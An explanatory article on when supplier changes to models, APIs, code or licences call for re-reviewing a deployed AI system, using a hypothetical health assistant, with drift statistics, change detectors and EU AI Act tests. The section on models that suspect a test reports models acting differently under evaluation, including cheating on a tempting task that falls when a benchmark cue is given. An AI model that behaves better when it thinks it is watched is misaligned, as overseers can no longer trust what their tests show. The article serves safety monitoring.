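# When changes to third-party models, code, licences and APIs call for a new safety review of a released AI system

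## What a release safety review approves, and what can change afterwards

In a release safety review, testers probe an AI system for harmful behaviour, and someone with authority in the organisation decides whether customers or the public may use it. Few organisations build everything they release. A company that offers a chatbot might download its language model from one developer, pay another for each query to a stronger model, and take most of its code from a public project. Any of these suppliers can change its part soon after the system is approved.

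A re-review is a new release safety review, full or partial, of a system already released. Organisations that plan for re-reviews write down in advance the conditions, called triggers, that will start either a re-review or a smaller round of re-testing. An organisation has to know what its first review covered to choose triggers well.

### What the review examines

NIST's *Manage*, part of the playbook that the US standards agency publishes with its AI risk framework, describes deciding whether a system achieves its intended purpose and whether its development or deployment should proceed. According to the agency, it is standard practice to formally weigh the system's risks against its benefits. Companies build their own procedures around that decision. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a central process that verifies, before release, that teams have dealt with the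 risks they found. A year earlier, the company reported in *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* that its reviews and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) had covered every flagship model it added to the Azure OpenAI Service, where it sells access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft could not know its customers' products in detail when it reviewed these models, and the customers still had to review those products themselves.

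A customer releases a system, which includes more than a model. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) discusses the International AI Safety Report's definition of a system as an application that combines at least one model with other parts, such as a content filter or the screen a user types into. The paper criticises this definition as too narrow because it leaves out users, whose behaviour also affects the system's safety. The criticism is fair, but the narrower definition is enough to show how much a supplier can change.

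### A health-information assistant and its suppliers

A hypothetical health-information assistant answers the public's questions about symptoms, medicines and test results. It depends on five upstream components, meaning parts that another party makes or controls.

The assistant answers everyday questions with an open-weight model, which is a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training, for anyone to download. The assistant's team pays a host to run this model. A host is a company that runs models, often made by others, and sells access to them. The host owns the serving infrastructure, which is the hardware, software and settings that run a model and return its answers.

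The system sends hard questions to a stronger model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The provider doesn't release this model's weights, so the team sees only what it sends and what comes back.

The team downloaded a safety classifier from a repository, a site where developers publish weights, code or data. A safety classifier is a small model that labels text as safe or unsafe, and Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard are real examples. The team also built a search index from a public dataset of medical articles, and the assistant looks up passages there before it answers. An open-source agent library, code that lets a model take actions through other programs, connects the assistant to outside tools such as a drug-interaction checker.

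| Component | Who can change it | What the team decides |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | Its developer publishes new versions; the host chooses the copy and settings it runs | Which host to pay and which model name to request |
| Hosted API model | The provider | Which questions to send, and with what instructions |
| Safety classifier | Its developer publishes new versions | Which version to download, and how strictly to block |
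| Search index | The dataset's maintainers add, edit and remove articles | When to rebuild the index, and how many passages to retrieve |
| Agent library and tools | The library's maintainers; the companies that run the tools | Which version to install and which tools to allow |

Each component also comes with a licence or terms of use written by the rights holder or provider. New terms can forbid a use that the reviewers assumed was allowed, even if the system's answers stay the same. Hosts and dataset maintainers are easy to overlook, but *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) includes both in the supply chain because they influence the system's final output.

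### Why the approval covers only the tested combination

Components approved separately may be unsafe together, so a team can't rely on those approvals alone when it swaps one component for another. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested this for document search by putting 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, first alone and then with the five best-matching paragraphs from English Wikipedia. Eight models became markedly less safe with the paragraphs. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, although only about one in twenty sets of retrieved paragraphs contained anything harmful. With harmless paragraphs alone, the rate was still 7.9%. One model turned a document about police use of GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit.

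Those models are old now, and the retrieved paragraphs varied from question to question. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) fixed the documents in advance and tested five open models. All five gave unsafe answers most often when one of the documents contained the harmful answer. Harmless documents on the same topic raised the unsafe rate for Qwen and slightly for Phi, but left it near or below the starting level for the other three. Random harmless documents produced the safest behaviour, so longer input alone does not cause the problem.

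Qwen's standalone safety score is a poor guide for anyone choosing a model. It was the third safest of the five models without documents, but the least safe when the documents contained the answer. A medical dataset is bound to include some passages with such answers, on overdoses for example, so the assistant's team would learn little from testing the model without its index.

The code around a model affects its safety less consistently. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports 60,112 scored evaluations of six models, run both directly and inside three scaffolds, which are programs that structure how a task is passed to a model. Two of the scaffolds barely lowered the pooled safety score, by 0.8 percentage points each. The third, which splits a question into pieces for separate calls and then merges the results, lowered it by 7.3 points. Some of that drop is probably a measurement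 artefact, because the splitting removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions, and question format alone moved scores by roughly 5 to 20 points.

The averages also leave out large differences between models. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the splitting scaffold made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. A team that updates its agent library cannot tell from the average whether its own model will score better or worse. Gringras concludes that each specific configuration needs its own test.

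*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents, neither able to reach a forbidden outcome alone, can reach it when their capabilities are combined. Its counterexample needs only three capabilities, two of which together yield the third. In the assistant, one tool might read a user's health records and another might send messages. Neither can leak the records alone, but together they could. The proof shows that checking each part separately doesn't guarantee that the whole system is safe, but it doesn't show how often real systems fail this way.

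Testing a model on its own is a reasonable way to shortlist models, but a poor basis for approving the finished assistant. An and colleagues found that the ranking of models from safe to unsafe stayed mostly the same when document search was turned on. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) therefore goes too far in dismissing safety claims about components, made without a context of use, as "merely technical artifice".

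### Nobody sees the whole system

A system's safety may depend on how its components combine, so someone should monitor the combination, but usually no one can. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a customer-service chatbot in which one organisation supplies the model, another hosts it, a client developer adds safety filters and company knowledge, and users personalise it further. Each party can generally see and control only the components it manages. Even when the model's weights are published, the software around it can remain opaque.

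Their worked example resembles the health assistant. An employee tells a workplace support chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database supplies the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside API classifies the case as a mental health crisis, and an open-weight model writes a crisis response. The employee's passing complaint about stress ends up as a formal report. Thorough tests of the open-weight model could miss this problem, because the model only responded to the crisis label it received.

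Neumann and Singh sort existing audits into those that examine models or single components in isolation and those that examine a finished application from the outside. Audits of isolated parts miss how the parts interact. An outside audit may detect a bad result without showing which interaction caused it. Their argument is conceptual and includes no measurements, but the experiments on retrieval and scaffolds provide some. Neumann and Singh add that the problem is worse because components blend, which makes it hard to isolate the one responsible, and because the supply chain can change while the system runs, for instance when an agent picks its own tools.

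The assistant's team can ask suppliers to warn it of risks, but it also needs its own tests. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a downstream organisation may not hear of a risk: the supplier may withhold what it knows, most likely for commercial confidentiality; it may not know that it has created a risk; or the risk may arise only when several suppliers' technologies are used together. A supplier's safety notice can therefore trigger a review only for risks that the supplier knows about and discloses.

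### Three layers of change

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the changes that providers make after release into three layers, by where they occur in the deployed system.

Changes to the **model layer** alter the weights, through further training or through quantisation, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to make it cheaper to run. On 31 July 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek began serving a new version of its V4-Flash model through its API, under the same model name. According to its *更新日志* (update log), DeepSeek kept the architecture and size the same and redid only the post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model follows instructions and what it refuses. The announcement gives nine benchmark scores, mostly for coding and agent work, and none for refusals or harmful answers. Two weeks later DeepSeek (2026) released a new version of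 the larger V4-Pro, again without changing the model names.

At the **system layer**, the provider keeps the same weights but changes something around them, such as the standing instructions, a safety classifier, the search component or the rules that route requests between models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* records a new biology classifier for the company's Fable models on 6 August 2026. It went live on Anthropic's own services first, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft platforms to follow, so for a time the same model had different safety checks depending on where a customer bought it. The checks cover many questions on toxicology and drug design, and they apply to search results and files as well as the user's message, so a passage from the assistant's own index could trigger one.

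Filters of this kind can affect ordinary questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?" in June 2026 sent the conversation to a weaker model. Within days, the same question got a normal answer.

**Surface layer.** The same model can behave differently in a provider's app and through its API. When Anthropic's checks block a question to a Fable model, the company's apps by default pass most such questions to a less capable model, which answers instead. Through the API, the request stops unless the customer has set up this fallback. If the assistant's team had done its safety testing in the app, it would have tested behaviour that its users never get.

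Abraham and Bucknall observe that governance rules mostly apply to the model layer, while many of the changes happen in the system layer. The same difficulty will arise with "substantial modification", a legal term from the EU AI Act.

### What a model name fixes

A snapshot is a model identifier meant to refer to one fixed version. OpenAI's model page *GPT-6 Astra* explains that snapshots let customers "lock in a specific version of the model" so that its behaviour stays consistent. An alias is an identifier that the provider may point to different versions over time. The two can be hard to tell apart. OpenAI's *Changelog* calls `chat-latest` a snapshot but adds in the same entry that the underlying model "will be regularly updated", which makes it an alias.

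The presence or absence of a date in a model's name doesn't reliably show whether the version is fixed, either. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that `claude-sonnet-4-6` refers to one fixed version, while `claude-sonnet-4-5`, which also has no date, points to the most recent dated snapshot of that model. Anthropic keeps the weights constant for each identifier but may change the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the rules for choosing each next word). It warns that these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. A snapshot therefore protects the assistant against most changes in the model layer but few in the system layer.

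Some changes come with no notice. Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change to a deployed system that materially affects users' experience and is not publicly disclosed. DeepSeek announced its July release, so that update was not silent, but a customer who never read the log would still have been surprised by it.

### Too few triggers and too many

An organisation can set too few triggers for a new review, or too many. With too few, its approval ends up applying to a system that no longer exists. If the assistant's team had approved `chat-latest` for hard questions on 6 May 2026, then by mid-August the signed approval would have described a model three versions back, because OpenAI logged further releases or updates under that name on 28 May, 24 June and 6 August.

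Review becomes a formality if too many changes trigger it. OpenAI's log has 31 entries from 4 May to 7 August 2026, including a redesigned website menu and a switch to billing by the minute, and OpenAI is only one of five suppliers. If every entry called for a full review, reviewers would sign off several changes a week, nearly all of them harmless, and would probably not look carefully at the one that mattered.

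Abraham and Bucknall propose matching the response to the evidence. A large shift in capabilities or refusals would trigger a full re-evaluation, and measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documentation. A changed component, such as a classifier or a search system, would be recorded in a log that the provider discloses. They offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations and leave open which behaviours matter most. The scheme is meant for providers, though a downstream team could borrow its structure but would need stricter rules for search. Under the proposal, a rebuilt index requires only a log entry until someone measures a shift in behaviour. Given the results on retrieved documents, a team running a health assistant should test for such a shift before the new index goes live.

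## Recording the approved system and detecting departures from it

To test a rebuilt search index against the old one, the assistant's team needs the old index and the answers the assistant gave with it. Both belong in the approved baseline, the record of the exact components, settings, terms and test results that an approval was based on. The team should assemble this record before release. Suppliers delete old versions and overwrite web pages, so parts of the record may be impossible to recover six months after release.

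### The inventory

The baseline starts with a list of components. Many software companies keep a software bill of materials, which lists the packages in each product. An AI bill of materials adds the models, datasets, prompts and hosted services. The assistant's team would record each component's version, supplier, source and dependencies. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for software inventories, have fields for models and datasets, so the team needn't design its own format.

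An inventory is most useful when a component turns out to have a problem. If someone finds a security hole in an agent library, the team can look up within minutes whether the assistant uses the affected version. But the inventory contains only what people entered, so the running system may not match it. It also lacks details of parts that suppliers don't disclose, such as the classifiers around the hosted API model.

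In the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), an industry group's guidance for people who audit model developers, auditors look for missing entries by comparing the model inventory with training logs and deployment pipelines. The assistant's team doesn't train models, but it could compare its own inventory with the packages on its servers and the model names on its suppliers' invoices. If a model appears on an invoice but not in the inventory, probably nobody reviewed it.

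### Hashes, fixed revisions and signatures

A file hash is a short string computed from a file's contents. With a modern hash function such as SHA-256, changing one bit of the file produces a different hash. If the team records the hash of its safety classifier at approval and the file in production has the same hash a year later, the classifier's weights have not changed. No other item in the baseline gives evidence this strong that a component is unchanged.

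A model with the same weights can still behave differently if the files around them change, so the team should also hash the tokeniser, which splits text into the units the model processes, and the template that formats a conversation as model input. For the search index, the team should hash both the dataset and the finished index. A changed hash is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show how serious the change is. For example, saving the same weights in another file format changes the hash but not the behaviour.

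Developers can replace files in a repository under the same name, so a download by name fetches whichever files are current. Most repositories give every saved state its own identifier, called a revision or commit. If the team's installation script specifies a revision, the download will either fetch the same files each time or fail with an error, for example because the owner has deleted the repository or restricted access to it.

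The team can solve that problem by storing an internal copy of the approved files on its own servers and installing only from there. Fixes then no longer arrive automatically, so a security hole in an agent library stays open until somebody notices the upstream fix. An internal copy also gives the team no control over the open-weight model, because the host runs its own copy on its own machines. For that model, the team's files serve only as a reference for comparison.

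A hash that the team computes after downloading a model can't reveal earlier tampering. If an attacker had already replaced the classifier in the repository, the team would hash the attacker's file, and every later check would match. To guard against this, the publisher can sign the files with a private key, and anyone can then check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows only that someone with the private key signed exactly these files. The key may have been stolen, and the publisher can also sign an unsafe model or a later version that is worse. The Cloud Security Alliance asks auditors to verify that developers sign their weights, keep them under version control and validate them before deployment. Validation matters because a signature protects only customers whose software checks it.

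### Snapshots and serving settings

The team cannot hash the hosted API model, but it can record the dated snapshot, the date of testing and the model name that many APIs return with each answer. These records show what the provider claimed to be serving. Even if the provider is honest, that claim usually covers only the weights, as with Anthropic's identifiers.

With some hosts, an exact model name doesn't guarantee that even the weights stay the same. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 29 January 2026 Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B, a different model about twice the size. Together AI announced the change in a public changelog. The name in a customer's requests would still have matched the one on record, so a customer who didn't read the changelog could have missed the change.

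Serving settings include the temperature (how randomly the model picks its next word), the maximum length of an answer, the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), the numerical precision of the weights and the classifier's blocking threshold. The team should explicitly set every parameter the API accepts, even when it wants the default value, because a provider can change a default without changing the model.

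The team cannot see every setting. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies on auditing hosts, notes that honest providers apply their own word-repetition penalties and default system prompts, usually without documenting them. In an earlier study, the company found such a penalty on a model developer's own service. The baseline should therefore separate the settings the team chose from those it assumes.

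### Terms, test results and assumptions

The team should save a dated copy of the full text of each licence and set of terms, because the supplier can later change the page behind a link. The copy shows which wording the reviewers read, and comparing it with the current page reveals any edits. The copy alone can't settle the legal question of whether the new wording binds existing users.

The team needs to record every test prompt, full answer and grade, because a summary such as "98% refused" will not show later which answers changed. It also needs to record which grader it used. Teams often grade answers with another language model, and if they use that model through an API, it is one more upstream component that can change. A stricter grader would make an unchanged assistant look worse. The team can check for this by having the current grader mark the stored answers again and comparing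 the new grades with the recorded ones.

The last item is the list of assumptions the approval relied on. For the health assistant, these might be that users are adults, that the connected tools can read records but not send messages, that the API provider does not keep health questions, and that a nurse looks at flagged conversations within a day. The list helps the team recognise a change that no test would catch, although it is not evidence about the system itself. If an update to the agent library let a tool send messages, the assistant's answers to all the test questions could stay the same, but the approval would no longer hold because the reviewers had assumed that no tool could leak a record. Each assumption needs a named person who will find out if it stops being true.

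### Clauses that require notice

A team can learn of changes most easily from the supplier, if the supplier is willing to disclose them. When Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues asked four hosts and developers about suspected changes (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025), xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Customers without a contractual right to an explanation may not get one either.

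If a notice clause covers "material changes", the provider decides what is material, and it may not consider a tighter biology filter material to a health chatbot. It is safer to list the changes that require notice: new weights, a different numerical precision, new filters or system prompts, new routing rules, and any redirection of a model name. The notice period should be longer than the team's own testing takes. If a full round of tests takes two weeks and the provider gives one week's notice, the new version will go live before testing is finished. The provider should also keep the old and new versions available together for a while so that the team can run them side by side.

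Providers will want an exception for emergencies and should have one, because a security fix shouldn't have to wait a month. In those cases, the clause can require notice shortly after the change. The clause should also permit automated safety tests, because the team plans to send hundreds of harmful requests through its account on a schedule, and an abuse filter could easily mistake them for an attack.

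A small company that pays by card has to accept standard terms, and can do little more than subscribe to changelogs. Even a well-drafted clause requiring notice of changes fails when the provider doesn't know about them. Chauvin and colleagues recount that in 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone found them, and at the peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

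### Running the same tests again

A regression set is a fixed set of test inputs that a team runs before and after a change to compare the results. The team also has to run it on a schedule to catch unannounced changes. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a testing guide from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, argues that a test at release cannot be enough when a provider may quietly update the model the next day. It treats a single passing run as weak evidence and steady scores over weeks as strong evidence.

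*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a conceptual paper on deploying language models safely, recommends testing each update on a persistent regression set and on a fresh set of different requests. Only the persistent set allows a direct comparison with the baseline. The fresh set helps show whether the system has come to do well on the familiar prompts but on little else.

They also define a simple measure of drift between two versions of a system:

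D = Pr[ g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x) ]

Here x is a request, and g is the type of outcome a version gives for it, such as answering, refusing or passing the case to a person. D is the share of requests whose outcome type differs between the versions. A team estimates D by counting the changed outcomes in its regression set. Abbas and colleagues stress that drift may include changes for the better. Teams use the measure to pick out requests that somebody should inspect.

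The measure does not detect whether answers are correct, which is an acknowledged limitation. If the old assistant gave the correct maximum dose of paracetamol and the new one gives twice that dose, both versions have "answered" and D does not change. Such an error may well be the most dangerous kind of change for a health assistant, so outcome drift needs to be measured alongside a score for correctness.

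Suppose the regression set holds 400 harmful requests, and the assistant refused 392 of them before an update and 380 after it. The stored answers show what happened to each prompt:

| | Refused after | Complied after | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Refused before | 377 | 15 | 392 |
| Complied before | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 380 | 20 | 400 |

Fifteen prompts flipped from refusal to compliance and three flipped the other way, so the drift is 18/400, or 4.5%. The refusal rate fell by only 3 points, from 98% to 95%, because the three new refusals offset three of the fifteen lost ones. With that 3-point drop, the number of harmful answers more than doubled, from 8 to 20.

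Both runs used the same prompts, but a common test of whether the gap could be due to chance ignores this. It treats the runs as separate samples of 400 and compares the two proportions. The resulting p-value is about 0.02, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about 2% of the time if nothing had changed.

The exact McNemar test compares each prompt's outcome before and after the update. It ignores the 382 prompts whose outcome stayed the same and uses only the 18 that flipped. If the update made no difference, each flip was equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. The chance of three or fewer heads in 18 tosses is 988/262,144, or 0.0038. Doubling it, to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction, gives about 0.008.

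In this example, both methods give a p-value below the usual 5% threshold. With a smaller change, whether anyone investigates can depend on the method. If eight prompts had flipped to compliance and one to refusal, the separate-samples method would give a p-value of about 0.14 and the paired test about 0.04.

Neither test replaces reading the answers. If nine prompts had changed from refused to answered and nine others from answered to refused, the refusal rate would be unchanged and the McNemar test would detect no difference, but the assistant would be answering nine harmful requests that it used to refuse.

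### Random variation between runs

A model can answer the same request differently on different days even if nothing has changed. At any temperature setting above zero, the software deliberately picks words partly at random. The remaining variation arises because the calculation differs slightly depending on which processor runs it and which other customers' requests the server processes in the same batch. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks and found that the probabilities it assigned to the next word fluctuated around steady averages.

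Lowering the temperature doesn't make a model's output repeatable across services. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, ran 100 queries on two open models through several APIs and on their own local copies, always asking for the most probable next word. The outputs never matched exactly. Word-for-word comparison will find differences every time, so a team has to compare graded outcomes.

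Graded outcomes also vary between runs of the same version. If the assistant refuses a borderline prompt with probability r, two runs will differ on it with probability 2r(1 − r). Twenty prompts at r = 0.5 would produce about ten flips, or 2.5% drift in a set of 400, without any update. The team should measure this background level before release by running the set several times on the approved version. The paired test is less affected by this variation because random flips go in both directions about equally.

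The paired test can give a false alarm if the team builds its regression set from prompts that the approved system refused, because every flip must then go towards compliance. Suppose the assistant refuses each of 60 prompts 90% of the time, but happened to refuse all of them on the day of selection. A second run of the same version would produce about six harmful answers and no offsetting improvements, for a p-value of 0.03. The team can avoid this by running all the prompts again after choosing them and using the new results as the baseline.

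### How often to test, and with how many prompts

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run daily, gives about 18 false alarms a year (365 × 0.05), or one every three weeks, which is often enough that people will learn to ignore them. A threshold of 0.1% would cut this to roughly one every three years, but it would also have missed the update in the example, which had a p-value of 0.008.

It works better to keep the 5% threshold and rerun the test immediately after an alarm, calling in a person only if the second run also fails. If the errors in the two runs are independent, this reduces false alarms to about one a year. The errors aren't fully independent if both runs are compared with the same baseline and it scored unusually high or low by chance, which is another reason to store several baseline runs. The team should also compare each run with the approved baseline, not just with the previous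 day's run, or small changes can add up unnoticed.

A system can pass every test in a safety check and still give harmful answers in use. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of getting no harmful answers to 300 harmful prompts would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. A clean run of 300 is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a failure rate of about 1%. At that rate, an assistant that receives 10,000 harmful requests a month could still give 100 harmful answers. The team would need about 3,000 clean tests to lower the bound to 0.1%. Both bounds assume that the prompts resemble a random sample of what users send, which a hand-written set doesn't.

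Statistical thresholds also work poorly for rare, severe failures. Even if every flip in the set goes towards compliance, the exact test needs six of them to reach significance at the 5% level. Abbas and colleagues argue that safety tests should separate failures by their consequences and set separate limits for severe ones. For the assistant, a single confirmed flip on a prompt about overdoses should be enough to start an inspection, whatever the p-value.

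### Detecting API changes from outside

Running 400 prompts every hour would be expensive and would usually show that nothing had changed. Several research groups have built cheaper tests that detect whether a hosted model has changed, but a fuller test is needed to assess whether it is still safe.

Chauvin and colleagues detect changes to a model using log probabilities, which are the model's scores for possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). Some APIs return these scores on request. The method sends the letter "x" several times, asking for one token of output each time, then averages the scores for each candidate token and compares the averages with earlier ones. In tests on small open models, it detected changes as slight as a single step of further training.

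Its drawback is that it works only where the provider returns log probabilities. When the researchers checked OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts, only 23% of the reachable endpoints (each one model as served by one provider) returned them. Providers can also make the probes more expensive, as OpenAI did in September 2025 when it began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when customers used them through OpenRouter.

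A newer method from Chauvin and colleagues needs only the model's text output. It relies on border inputs, which are prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely first token. At the lowest temperature a model usually gives the same first token every time, but on a border input it alternates between two. A tiny change in the weights breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing. To find border inputs, they send random short prompts three times each and keep those that produce more than one answer. They then sample each of these 50 times as a reference, and each later check needs only three samples from each of five prompts. About three-quarters of the 131 commercial endpoints they examined had at least one border input.

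Chauvin and colleagues used log probabilities to monitor 189 live endpoints every hour for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes. Thirty-four of them affected open-weight models, and none affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints. In a separate study, Chauvin and colleagues used border inputs and found lasting changes on 8 of 53 live endpoints in 23 days. Together AI's changelog confirms one of the eight, the Mistral redirection, but most of the changes in both studies remain unconfirmed. For the health assistant, the results suggest that the open-weight model on a rented host needs closer monitoring than the closed model behind the API, even though the open model's weights are public.

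Hourly tests at a 5% threshold would produce over 400 false alarms per endpoint each year. To avoid this, the log-probability study reported a change only when its measure rose at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average and passed a fixed minimum.

These detectors compare a service with its own past, so they can't detect that a host has substituted a cheaper model from the first day. This matters for re-review decisions mainly when the team tested its own downloaded copy or the host mixes models from one request to the next. Otherwise, the approval tests would have covered the cheaper model too.

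Cai and colleagues tested ways to detect a substituted model and found that most of the text-based ones worked poorly. Trained classifiers could not distinguish the output of a full-precision model from that of its quantised version, scoring about 50%, the same as guessing. Asking the model to identify itself did not help, because models can give their family name at best. Quantisation also barely changed benchmark scores, lowering Llama-3-70B's from 78.2% to 77.8% on a general knowledge test. The border-input method has since detected very small changes from text alone, but its controlled tests covered further training, deleted weights and random noise, not quantisation.

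*API-TAIL* addresses hosts that send only a fraction of requests to a substitute model. The auditor collects 200 answers and uses a local copy of the advertised model to calculate how surprising each answer is. Legitimate settings such as a higher temperature make the whole batch more surprising, so the method first adjusts for that shift. It then counts the answers that are still highly surprising, which probably came from another model. The method works only for models whose weights the auditor can download.

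The method also caught almost nothing in what may be the most relevant case, when the substitute was the previous release of the same Qwen model, served from the developer's own platform under ordinary user settings. This was true even when a quarter of the answers came from the older version.

| Method | What it requires | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities (Chauvin and colleagues, 2025) | An API that returns them | AUC 0.915 | $0.14 a year, hourly |
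| Border inputs (Chauvin and colleagues, 2026) | Text output | AUC 0.9 | $2.20 a year, hourly |
| Repeating 100 benchmark questions (Chauvin and colleagues, 2025) | Text output | AUC 0.878 | $332 a year, hourly |
| *API-TAIL* | Text output and the model's weights | Detects 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings; false alarms at most 6.9% | Under $0.16 per audit, plus a few minutes on one graphics processor |

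AUC is the chance that a detector gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC figures come from models with at most 9 billion parameters and from slightly different sets of changes, so the small gaps between them mean little. The yearly costs assume GPT-4.1's prices and differ enough to matter.

Secure hardware offers firmer evidence than any of these methods. Some processors have a sealed area that can issue a signed statement of which code and weights it has loaded, which would give a customer something close to a file hash for a hosted model. Cai and colleagues found that using this feature on an Nvidia H100 with 64 simultaneous requests reduced total output by less than 3% and made the first word take 16% longer to arrive. However, the provider has to offer the feature, because a customer can't add it from outside.

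For the assistant, it makes sense to run a cheap detector every hour and the regression set whenever the detector raises an alarm. The scheduled regression runs should continue as well, because a probe such as "x" can miss some changes, such as a new filter that acts only on questions about toxicology. Some of the regression prompts should also rotate because, as Cai and colleagues point out, a dishonest provider could recognise fixed test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

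### Models that suspect a test

The model may recognise a test and behave differently as a result. The evidence suggests that this difference is not constant, so it can distort a before-and-after comparison. A constant difference would do little harm because it would affect both runs equally.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, compares how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in safety tests and in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests, whereas one would fear that models do better when tested. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's correct purpose or a false one moved its results substantially, in opposite directions.

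A small experiment on Anthropic's models suggests otherwise. In the forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes giving two versions of Claude Fable a task designed to tempt them into cheating, and calls the results very tentative. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

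Between 5.1 and 5.2, cheating fell by 23 points without the line and by 46 points with it. A team that checked the upgrade with a regression set that looked like a benchmark would therefore have seen twice the improvement, and half of it might not appear in real use. The experiment covers a single artificial task, so the size of the effect may not be the same for medical questions. But the problem is general, because an update can change how a model responds to tests as well as how it responds to users.

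One possible check is to read the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, though a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. This check may also become less dependable. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the Institute's tests of models before release, several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

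OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three methods: fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The assistant's team can do a modest version of this by writing test prompts in the style of real questions, including typing errors, and sending them with the same system prompt and tools that users get. It can also have a clinician grade a random sample of real conversations before and after each update, with users' permission. If the regression scores improve but the clinician's grades don't, the team should rely on the grades.

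## Legal tests for when a changed system must be assessed again

When tests detect a change, the assistant's team has to find out whether any law requires a new assessment. The EU AI Act requires one after a "substantial modification", but only for high-risk systems.

A system can be high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, for which EU product law requires an outside assessment, as it does for many medical devices. It can also be high-risk if its purpose appears in Annex III of the Act, which includes uses in recruitment, education and critical infrastructure. An assistant that only explains medical topics probably falls outside both groups. If the team offers it as a way for users to find out what their own symptoms mean, it is probably medical device software and likely to be high-risk. Suppose the team offers it this way.

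### What counts as a substantial modification

Under the Act, the provider is the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider completes a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security, among others. Under Article 3(23), a later change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment, and if it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

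If the team connects a tool that orders prescription medicines, the assistant's purpose changes. If the API provider replaces its model and the assistant starts to get doses wrong more often, the purpose stays the same, but the change affects compliance with the accuracy requirement. A monthly rebuild of the search index by a procedure that the assessment covered is foreseen, so it isn't a substantial change. A supplier's update can count as substantial because the definition doesn't depend on who makes the change.

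It is less clear whether an improvement counts as a substantial modification, since a better model also literally "affects" compliance. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, traces the concept to the Blue Guide, the European Commission's handbook on product rules. The Blue Guide's test is whether the nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased. By that standard, a more accurate model would not be a substantial modification unless it also brought a new or greater danger.

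Under Article 43(4), the system must then go through a new conformity assessment, even if it stays with its current user. According to CERRE, under the Blue Guide a manufacturer does not have to repeat tests on aspects that the modification did not affect. An AI team should use that allowance carefully, since even a new search index can change which requests a model refuses.

### Changes planned in advance

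For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance, assessed at the start and described in the technical documentation. CERRE adds that the changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment. The general definition also excludes foreseen changes to systems that don't learn after release, but it sets no standard for how precisely the provider must foresee them.

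Providers therefore have what CERRE calls a strategic choice about how broadly to define the first assessment. The assistant's team might write that it will "adopt newer versions of the hosted model from time to time". The team would then have foreseen the change but not its effects, because it couldn't have assessed a model that didn't exist yet. A regulator would have good reason to reject that plan. A more convincing plan would name the supplier, the tests a new version must pass and the results that would stop the switch, such as one confirmed harmful answer about overdoses.

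### Who has to carry out the new assessment

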